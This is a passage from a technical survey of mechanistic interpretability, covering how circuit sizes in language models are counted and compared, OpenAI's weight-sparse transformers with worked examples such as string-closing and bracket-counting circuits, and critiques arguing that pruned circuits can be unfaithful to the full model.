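|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 40 | 400 | 4% | 4% |
| Random pruning | 40 | 120 | 1.2% | 4% |
| Pruning that spares the circuit | 40 | 200 | 2% | 6.7% |
| Random pruning, and the task now needs half the nodes | 20 | 30 | 0.3% | 1% |

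The number of edges falls in all three cases, but the task depends on fewer parts only in the last. Random pruning just thins the circuit, removing connections while keeping the same number of parts. The same happens in pruned vision transformers, covered in a later section. If pruning spares the circuit, as it might well do when the method keeps the most useful weights, the circuit has half as many edges but makes up a larger share of what is left.

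A drop in edges therefore indicates concentration only if it exceeds the drop that pruning would cause among any fixed set of nodes. That expected drop can be very large. If only one weight in a thousand survived in the toy layer, the original 40 nodes would have 0.4 edges between them on average. Readers can take this baseline into account if a paper reports nodes alongside edges and divides the edge count by the surviving weights as well as the original ones.

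### Edges that stay on without being counted

Researchers sometimes count the edges of one subgraph but report the accuracy of another. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways of running a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges the search selected carry their real values. In source-level evaluation, any node with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges.

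Source-level evaluation can leave on many more edges than the circuit contains. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: one to each of the 12 MLP blocks, three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, and one to the output. If a circuit contains just one of these edges, source-level evaluation also leaves on the other 408.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must predict D. They extracted circuits under five conditions that differed in how common the tokens were, and defined the core as the edges that appeared under all five. In Pythia-1.4b, this core was 85 percentage points more accurate under source-level than edge-level evaluation. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 points. Across the five models, the core's accuracy ranged from 51 to 99 percent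 at source level and from 12 to 62 percent at edge level.

The 85 points apply to the shared core, which is much smaller than a full circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b averaged 88 percent accuracy at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. The inflation is greatest for incomplete subgraphs, which are also the ones that look impressively small. Source-level evaluation is reasonable when a study reports circuit size in nodes, since keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, but it is misleading when a study reports the number of selected edges alongside the accuracy of a larger subgraph.

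Ablating a node affects all its outgoing edges at once, as Miller and colleagues point out, so comparing node circuits with edge circuits requires a conversion. For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use the weighted edge count, which counts a node as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only a fraction of the coordinates of a component's output, the measure counts the same fraction of the component's outgoing edges.

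By this rule, a first-layer head in GPT-2 small counts as 409 edges. A last-layer head counts as only 2, because it can feed only the last MLP block and the output. Each of the 768 coordinates of the first-layer head's output counts as about half an edge. Node-based methods score badly as a result. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the node version of EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.27 (zero is best), against 0.03 for the edge version. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor scores of node circuits to the many edges each node includes. The conversion allows node and edge circuits to be compared, but it also counts connections that the behaviour may not use.

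### Irrelevant neurons inside important components

A coarse graph can also hide how much of each component the behaviour needs. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learn masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons in one run. The masks work as in Edge Pruning, but on these nodes instead of edges. The loss rewards a close match to the full model and a clear margin for the correct answer, and penalises the number of active nodes. If a block's mask ends at 0, everything inside the block is removed too. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 masks, and a run took 350 seconds, about an eighth of Edge Pruning's time.

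On the Greater-Than task, the method kept 9 of the 144 heads, 6 of the 12 MLP blocks and 9.1 percent of the neurons in the blocks' first layers. Those neurons are all in the six remaining blocks, where they make up about 18 percent of the total, so more than four fifths of the neurons were dispensable even in the blocks it kept. Edge Pruning kept 36 heads and all 12 MLP blocks on this task. The two circuits matched the model about equally well, with KL divergences of 0.048 and 0.044.

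The result for indirect object identification is weaker. Roughly half of the first-layer neurons in the remaining blocks could be removed, but the circuit's divergence from the model was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning. Some of the extra pruning may have made the circuit less faithful to the model.

Part of the contrast with edge methods comes from the counting rule. Haider and colleagues treat a node in an edge circuit as removed only if it has no edges left, so an MLP block with a single remaining edge is counted as keeping all 3,072 of its neurons. Edge methods with coarse nodes can't remove individual neurons anyway. But even DiscoGP, which masks individual weights, removed almost no neurons on indirect object identification. A neuron stays active unless all its incoming weights are gone, and each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768. If a method keeps 2 percent of the weights, an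 average neuron still has about 15.

Like any resample ablation, the method can also treat neurons as dispensable when they carry only what the two prompts share, even if the model needs them to produce a year at all. The masks don't show which of the surviving nodes exchange information, so to estimate the number of edges, Haider and colleagues have to assume that all surviving nodes are connected to one another.

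### Circuits made of neurons

The usual reason for avoiding neurons as nodes is that so many are polysemantic. Researchers expected a circuit of neurons to be much larger than a circuit of learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and feature circuits were no sparser. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

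Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons partly because of how they defined a neuron. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations, then uses a second weight matrix to mix them into the output it adds to the residual stream. Those comparisons used the coordinates of this output as their baseline. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to line up its features with individual neurons, while nothing comparable acts on the output's coordinates. Usage of the term still varies, and Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of any hidden vector.

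Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when scored with integrated gradients. The rest of the gap closed with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the current input before computing gradients. The finding that neurons are "as sparse as features" therefore depends partly on how the neurons are ranked, though the final tests used the unmodified model.

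Two details of the counting affect how to read the figure of 200. Attention heads are not nodes in this graph, so they run normally and add nothing to the circuit's size. The feature circuits in the comparison can also include error nodes, because a sparse autoencoder never reproduces the original activations exactly. A single error node contains everything the features did not capture, yet it counts the same as a feature with a clear meaning.

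A circuit with few nodes can still have very many edges. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them on each prompt, and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Some methods that rewrite a model's layers as a few units with dense connections also produce circuits with few nodes and many edges.

Even the node count was too high for a person to take in at once. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in five cases out of six, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence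 that the groups do roughly what their labels describe, but they contain less than a tenth of the circuit's neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large to interpret easily.

### What a size claim has to state

A circuit's size means little without the unit counted, the total it is measured against, and the ablation used to test the circuit. The ablation matters because a subgraph that works under one ablation can fail under another. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by substituting values from contrasting prompts. When they repeated one of their tests with zero ablation, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. Circuits that passed this stricter test would presumably have had to be larger.

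The faithfulness target matters just as much. In the same study, moving the pruning threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. Changing the target can also change which of two models has the smaller circuit, as Elimadi (2026) reports for two versions of GPT-2 small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

The table states the sizes of five circuits in full.

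| Circuit | Size | Out of | Replacement for removed parts | Match to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia-410m (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 3,465 edges between components, one input per head | 80,581 | contrasting prompt | KL 0.29 |
| Copying, Pythia-1b (same study) | 941 edges, as above | 10,009 | contrasting prompt | KL 0.48 |
| Boolean expressions, CodeLlama-13B (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 1,041 edges between components, three inputs per head | 3,872,820 | contrasting prompt | same answer on 90% of prompts |
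| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small (Haider and colleagues) | 9 heads and about 3,350 first-layer MLP neurons | 144 heads and 36,864 neurons | contrasting prompt | KL 0.048 |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | about 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each position | about 459,000 per position | average value | near-perfect faithfulness |

Only the two Pythia circuits share both a unit of counting and an ablation method. Even so, comparing their sizes, 941 and 3,465 edges, is useful only if they match their models equally well.

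## Small circuits in language models trained with sparse weights

The best case for treating a small circuit as a simple mechanism comes from Gao and colleagues, who released their weight-sparse models in November 2025 and published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They measure each circuit's size by its number of individual weights, use the same kind of ablation throughout, and prune every circuit to the same level of task performance, so their comparisons avoid most of the mismatches described above. They also worked out by hand what a few of the circuits do, so readers can compare the low weight counts with the mechanisms themselves.

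### Training with most weights at zero

The models are GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. They are trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. Training is ordinary except that after each optimizer step, which adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, the algorithm keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of a weight that would otherwise be kept.

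The model starts dense, and the fraction of weights it keeps falls linearly over the first half of training (the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models), reaching one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that the milder limit on activations, which keeps only the largest quarter, also helps, but that too tight a limit makes the models perform worse for a given circuit size.

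The zero weights should discourage superposition. Each neuron has only a few connections, and if a concept is spread over many channels, every neuron that uses it needs a connection to each of those channels. If the concept is stored in one channel, each of those neurons needs only one connection for it.

Two parts of the design relax the sparsity constraint. Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons and channels become permanently inactive. The models also have a dense table, with about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current one. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which, and the table is easy enough to interpret without circuit analysis.

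### Twenty tasks and a sixteenfold difference

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues built 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. Another is to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The mask search's target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation. Gao and colleagues average the edge counts across tasks using a geometric mean, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

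Mean ablation suited these tasks better than replacing activations with values from contrasting prompts, which gave better scores in early experiments but less satisfying circuits. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a search that swaps values between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Tuning the search takes 256 runs for each combination of model and task, and the early runs tend to give poor results. A final step rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores because pruned models are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

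The main comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, so they predict Python equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The ratio was similar at every target loss tested, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15. The circuits are nearly matched on fidelity, but the search selects each one to reach a target loss on the task, not to reproduce its own model's behavior.

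The number of nodes in a circuit can fall by much less than the sixteenfold drop in edges. If a circuit in a dense layer joins 40 inputs to 40 outputs through 1,600 edges, a sixteenfold reduction leaves 100 edges, which is still enough to connect all 80 nodes. The random-pruning baseline from the previous section can't show whether the drop reflects concentration or thinning, because it requires a fixed set of nodes and the dense and sparse models were trained separately. The sparse model's circuits still have far fewer edges to trace, which is useful to a human reader.

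Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary by ablating only its nodes and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task fell sharply, which rules out backup components like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The result is weaker evidence that each node is necessary, because losing a single indispensable node would be enough to break the behaviour.

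Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and varied the total number of parameters, zeros included, up to roughly a billion. Among models with the same total, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were less capable, as measured by pretraining loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and a lower loss. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

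Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Two models with the same design can therefore differ in circuit size because one trained for longer, and the model with larger circuits may have the lower loss.

### Closing a string

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues explain is for closing a string. The prompt contains an opening bracket and quote, which the tokenizer treats as one token, either `("` or `('`. After some text, the model has to produce the matching quote and closing bracket. The circuit does this in two stages.

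1. The first MLP block has one neuron for double quotes and one for single quotes. Each neuron reads one channel of the token's embedding, and both write to the same two channels of the residual stream. One of those channels is positive after either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it records the type.
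2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector channel to decide where to look and the type channel to decide what to copy. The last token always sends out the same query, which matches any position where the detector is positive. The head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the prompt, where the sign of the copied value favours one closing quote over the other.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value channels, and seven points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Two of the edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, and the other three belong to the attention head. The query has no incoming edge because it is constant.

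Each part of this circuit has a role that fits in a sentence, and the roles add up to the behaviour. This is close to what the inference from size to simplicity assumes. The description is only slightly simplified. Fixing the query at a constant across all the training text, including text unrelated to this task, increased the loss about 18 percent as much as removing the head's output.

The string circuit is also unusually small. On the chart comparing models of different sizes, the axis for average circuit size runs from about 500 to 4,000 edges. Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they interpreted because the circuits for them looked simple, and they trimmed those circuits further by hand. The string circuit shows that a sparse model can contain a mechanism this clear, but it isn't typical of the circuits the search returns.

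### Counting brackets by averaging

The second task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. According to Gao and colleagues, the model does this in three steps. First, the embedding of an opening bracket activates three channels of the residual stream. Then an attention head in layer 2 combines these into a single value that marks opening brackets, averages it over all the tokens so far, and writes the average to channel 1249. Finally, a head in layer 4 reads that channel and switches on only if the average is high enough, which raises the score of `]]`.

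The model therefore uses the density of opening brackets as a stand-in for depth, which can go wrong. For example, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
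| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues tested the real model for both kinds of failure. Stray opening brackets in a comment above a flat list made it output `]]`. On nested lists of up to 70 elements, the probability of the correct answer fell as the list grew, until `]` became more likely. The decline followed the value of channel 1249, as the averaging account implies. The full, unpruned model also failed on the long lists, as did dense models of similar capability.

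These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size. Another circuit with the same number of nodes and edges could keep a running tally that rises at each opening bracket and falls at each closing one. It would get the same score on the task but would also give the right answer on long lists. Only someone who knew how each circuit worked could say which would fail. Even a reader who knew the natural label for channel 1249, "nesting depth", would expect the length of the list to make no difference.

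The predictions also cover the full model's behavior on inputs outside the task. The full model had the same weaknesses as the pruned circuit, and it failed in a way that matched the explanation. If the pruned circuit used a different mechanism from the full model, there would be no particular reason to expect them to share these weaknesses.

The failure on long lists is only modest evidence by itself, because someone who had never seen the circuit might also guess that long lists are harder. The link to channel 1249 and the comment that causes the model to make an error on a flat list are stronger evidence, because they are more specific to the explanation. Dense models also fail on long lists, so the weakness isn't a quirk of sparse training. They may average brackets in the same way, but they could also fail for other reasons.

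The circuit in the simplified diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is smaller than the one the model uses. The diagram leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which contribute to the behaviour but, according to Gao and colleagues, mostly repeat or amplify existing signals. To compensate for removing them, they scaled up two of the remaining nodes. They tested the layer-3 simplification by replacing that layer's contribution to channel 1249 with a linear function of the layer-2 signal. This raised the loss over the whole training distribution by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely. The simplified circuit is small partly because the researchers judged some nodes redundant, which they could do only after understanding the circuit.

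### Edges that lead out of the circuit

In all these examples, the researchers began with a task. They knew, for example, that the model could close strings, so they wrote prompts that tested this and pruned everything the model didn't need to handle them. Someone looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to test would have to start from the weights instead, by picking a node, following its edges and working out what its neighbours do. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models will eventually allow this, so for each circuit they also counted all the edges that connect its main components to the rest of the model.

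| Task | Main components | All edges attached to them | Outlook without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 MLP neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41 (the circuit uses 9) | optimistic |
| Nested lists | 6 channels | 283, and 1,217 more for the omitted nodes | probably difficult |
| Type of a variable | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | possibly difficult |

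The last column gives Gao and colleagues' assessment. The third task is a version of the set-or-string task in which the variable is always called `current`. The model solves it in two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the variable receives its value, either `set()` or an empty string. When the name appears later, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues present this as a partial explanation of a circuit that they couldn't fully separate into meaningful parts.

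All three totals are low compared with a dense model. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, a single MLP neuron has 4,096 edges, half incoming and half outgoing. A person could look at all 41 edges around the string circuit in an afternoon. With the 283 edges around the bracket circuit, each leading to a node with its own edges, the number to check grows quickly, and a person can't tell from the weights which few matter for brackets.

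The unused edges also show that these components have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines the two quote neurons in the released model. The string circuit uses one input to each neuron, but both have others. Some inputs to the double-quote neuron matter around the quotes in dictionaries and docstrings (the descriptive text at the start of a Python function), and one input to the single-quote neuron matters inside lists of quoted items. All of these uses involve quotes, so the neurons' labels remain fairly accurate outside the task. The nine-edge circuit still covers only part of what the neurons do, and its size doesn't indicate how varied the rest is.

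### Are the other nodes as clear?

Pruning selects nodes that are useful for one sharply defined task, and such nodes may be easier to describe than their neighbours. If so, a mostly obscure model could still contain clear circuits. Gao and colleagues address this briefly, saying that randomly selected nodes "seem to be somewhat interpretable". They excluded dead nodes before sampling, and add that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

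Leo Gao, the lead researcher, drew a sharper contrast in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared within a month of the paper. It describes random neurons and connections as "generally not nearly as interpretable" as those in the isolated circuits. Both statements can be true, since a neuron can be "somewhat interpretable" and still be much harder to interpret than the quote neurons. The essay's version is more informative for judging the method, because it implies that the worked examples overstate how readable the whole model is. The rule that every neuron keeps at least four weights may account for some of the gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that it preserves neurons the model doesn't need, which would make a random sample look less interpretable.

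*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by researchers independent of the OpenAI team, measures the interpretability of single weights. The method picks nonzero MLP weights at random, sets each to zero, and gives a language model the passages where the predictions change most. The language model writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". The test then restores the weight only where the rule applies. A rule passes if this recovers at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. It must also hold on ten fresh samples of text.

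| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 9.6% |
| SimpleStories, dense, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two SimpleStories models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set of children's stories. Sparse training made the share of weights with a reliable rule about six times as large. This supports the claim that sparsity makes the whole model clearer, because nobody chose these weights for their role in a task. But about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues still failed the test for a reliable rule.

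Some of those failures probably result from the test's limits. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a sentence would fail however clear its role. One weight in the string-closing circuit suppresses the closing quote while a string is still open. Against a pass mark of 0.75, its best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. A passing rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

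### Limits of the method

Gao and colleagues report that some nodes have a single meaning across all the training text, but others don't. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be efficient, in which case more sparsity wouldn't remove it. They also suggest that making the models much wider might remove it.

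They also tested whether each node in their circuits could be read as just "present" or "absent", by replacing its activation with one of two fixed values. If this works, a person explaining the circuit doesn't have to account for how strongly the node fires. With the total number of parameters held fixed, models with more nonzero weights were generally less affected by the replacement, although their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, and a node with three clear levels (no list, flat list, nested list) would fail the test despite being easy to explain. Even so, a search for the smallest circuits could favour models whose nodes need longer descriptions.

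Gao and colleagues' ablation test, which fixes supposedly irrelevant nodes at their average values, is also less strict than causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace each of those nodes with its value on another randomly chosen text, and swap the values of any two nodes or states that they claim mean the same thing. The model's behaviour has to survive both changes. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates their main results but argues that the circuits don't match the model's real computation. The next section discusses this dispute.

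The most serious practical limit is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units built for this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the chip either multiplies mostly by zero or uses its slower units. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it, and they rule out training frontier models this way. A later section covers their attempt to link a sparse model to an existing dense one.

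### Scaling since 2025

The models in Gao and colleagues' size comparison had at most 14.8 million nonzero weights. GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, had about 117 million parameters. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, they said their long-term aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. In Gao's essay, Gao sets a nearer target of an interpretable GPT-1, provided that researchers can find better measures of interpretability and optimise for them.

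There has been little visible progress toward larger sparse models. The 2026 conference version still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats both this limit and the point that training takes a lot of compute.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), the closest newer scaling study, limits activations and leaves the weights dense. It covers 35 five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, with varying MLP block widths and limits on how many neurons may fire at each token. Lowering that limit from 64 to 8 worsened performance only slightly, and a model about 2.3 times as wide made up the difference. In the main model, each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 fire at each token. Descriptions of its neurons could be used to predict when they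 would fire with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

Its circuits are also small. For 14 of 15 further prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that preserved at least 95 percent of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12 neurons. This median isn't directly comparable to the 12 nodes of the string circuit. Each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, and its size doesn't include attention heads. The string circuit works for every prompt in its task, and its 12 nodes include every attention channel it needs.

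Sparse weights may also be less necessary for interpretable components than they seemed in 2025. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that short descriptions can predict when MLP neurons in ordinary dense language models fire.

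## Whether the extracted circuit is what the model computes

A pruned model that closes strings correctly may follow the same steps as the full model, or it may use a shortcut that works only because most of the model is switched off. If it uses a shortcut, we learn nothing about the full model from the circuit's small size. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a circuit can fail to match its model. It can give different answers, or it can give the same answers by a different algorithm. Faithfulness scores detect only different answers. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether the algorithm is the same, and the nearest proxy requires too much computation to be practical.

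In February 2026, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Jacob Drori looked for both kinds of mismatch in weight-sparse models. Drori's post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeats the main results of Gao and colleagues, then describes four ways the circuits fail to match their models.

### What replicated

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on children's stories. One was dense, with 128 channels and 1.4 million weights. The other three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. In the sparsest, one in 500 weights was nonzero.

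In the first of three tasks, the pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". In the two-name task, a simple version of indirect object identification, it continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", matching the first name. In the question task, it chooses between a question mark and a full stop.

On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. This comparison is looser than the original sixteenfold one because Drori didn't give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights. But it is more informative in one respect, because Drori counts nodes, while the sixteenfold figure is for edges, and thinning can't explain a drop in nodes. The dense model was also the narrowest of the four, so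 it had the fewest nodes to begin with.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It writes to a channel that is positive when that name is female and negative when it is male, and this channel lowers the score of "him". Drori based this description on activations in the pruned model.

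### A circuit for a nonsense task

For the first test, Drori changed the correct answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search therefore had to find a circuit that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for the "correct" word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

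The search can do this because its objective rewards correct answers, regardless of what the full model predicts. A search that minimises KL divergence from the full model, as Edge Pruning does, should reject the nonsense circuit, because the full model still predicts a pronoun there. But changing the objective wouldn't by itself detect the failures below, in which the circuit and the model agree on the prompts used for the search.

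Drori finds it "somewhat reassuring" that the nonsense circuit is three times as large. Its size gives a rough baseline for how many nodes the search needs to build a behaviour the model doesn't have. A 10-node circuit is well below that baseline, so it is more likely to reflect something in the model, while a 30-node circuit for an equally simple task could be largely a product of the search. But with only one such comparison, we don't know how the baseline varies between tasks and models.

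### The same answers by different steps

In one circuit for the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as expected. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, which determine where it attends, so in the pruned model it attends equally to every token.

The circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining value channels respond strongly to names and barely to anything else, so averaging over the whole prompt passes on little besides the name. In a seven-token prompt, the name's signal arrives at one seventh of its full strength, and it would be weaker in a longer one. Someone relying on this circuit would expect the head to fail to track the name in long sentences, much as the bracket-counting circuit fails to track depth in long lists. A head that attends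 directly to the name does not dilute the signal this way.

Nodes can also change their role when the rest of the model is ablated. Drori gives three examples.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, two-name task | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Attention output in layer 1, two-name task | at the last token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name |
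| MLP output in layer 1, question task | separates questions from other sentences | doesn't separate them at the last token |

The first example is the least damaging. The node's value is higher for male names than for female names in both the circuit and the full model, so it may carry the same distinction with a constant added. Ablating earlier nodes could easily cause such a shift. The other two are more serious because, in the full model, the node lacks the information it supposedly carries. A clear and correct description of these nodes in the circuit could therefore be false for the full model.

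The last test used prompts slightly different from those in the search. For the two-name task, Drori searched only with prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On all of those prompts, the right answer is both the pronoun that matches the first name and the pronoun that doesn't match the second, so a model could use either rule. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

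The full model was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search on this model 100 times, changing only the random start and the order of the data. Of these runs, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they contained only the second rule.

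The second rule may still exist in the full model. A model that relied mainly on the first rule and slightly on the second would do somewhat worse when the rules disagree, which fits the drop from 89 to 81 percent. In that case, the search found a real but minor part of the model and missed the part that usually decides the answer. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably fix this failure, but only because Drori knew which two rules to separate. Researchers studying a behaviour that nobody understands yet wouldn't know which prompts to add.

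Gao and colleagues' test of necessity doesn't rule out these problems, because it shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the model but not that they play the same role there as in the circuit. As a related check, Drori ranked all the model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Drori doesn't put much weight on this result, because the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning and may only have been supplying something like a constant offset.

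### How normalization amplifies the remaining nodes

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block and before computing the final scores. In Gao and colleagues' models, this step divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of the typical size of its entries, so the result always has about the same overall size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes add to the stream, so the RMS falls, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left. Drori confirmed that the RMS after the last layer is lower in pruned models than in full ones.

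Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that favours "she" over "he", for a total of 10, and the RMS of the whole stream is 5. Normalization divides the total by the RMS, so the preference for "she" is 10 / 5 = 2. A circuit keeps two of the 20 nodes and ablates most of the rest of the model, which reduces the total to 1 and the RMS to 0.5. The preference is still 1 / 0.5 = 2.

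| | Signal for "she" | Divided by | Preference | Probability of "she" over "he" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Circuit with 2 of the 20 nodes | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Same circuit, divisor from the full model | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 |

The two-node circuit meets the usual target loss of 0.15 with a tenth of the signal. Both nodes contribute to the answer in the full model, so a description of what they do could be accurate. But the circuit's size is wrong, because the search found only two of the 20 nodes the full model uses to produce this preference.

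The last row of the table shows the remedy that Drori tried. Freezing the normalization means running the full model on each prompt, storing the numbers it divides by, and using those numbers in the pruned model as well. As expected, freezing made circuits much larger at a given loss. Drori considers it the right way to prune. (For pruned vision models, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses a clamp that limits the amplification instead.)

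Freezing had mixed effects on the two-name task. On same-gender prompts, the new circuits did better than before in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. The worse result surprised Drori, and tuning might explain it. Drori chose the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a single unlucky choice could have affected every run for the smaller model.

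Freezing also leaves a similar loophole in the original procedure, because the procedure ends by rescaling the circuit's output scores. Multiplying them by 10 would turn the frozen circuit's preference of 0.2 back into 2.

### How ablations cancel out

A circuit can also score well because of what the search deleted. Suppose two nodes, P and Q, happen to affect the choice between "when" and "is". The table shows how much each node adds to the model's score for "when" minus its score for "is".

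| | Rita | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Node P | +2 | −2 |
| Node Q | −2 | +2 |
| Full model, with both | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit, with P only | +2 | −2 |

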